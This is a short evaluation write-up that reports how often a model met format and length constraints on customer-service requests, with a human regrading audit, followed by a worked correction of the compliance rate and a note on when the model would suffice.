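"We sampled 300 requests with format or length constraints from our customer service records. We gave the model each request in three phrasings, five times per phrasing, at the default temperature and high reasoning effort. It met every constraint in 96.1% of responses (95% interval 94.6% to 97.6%, allowing for repeated answers to the same request). All 15 responses complied on 88% of requests. Compliance was lowest for exact word counts, at 81%. Two people rechecked 200 passes and 100 failures, and found that three of the passes and six of the failures had been graded incorrectly."

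A reader can use the last sentence to correct the first percentage. If 1.5% of the passes were actually violations and 6% of the failures were compliant, the true compliance rate is about 94.9%. A customer who requires 90% could reasonably accept the model for requests like these, unless they need exact word counts.
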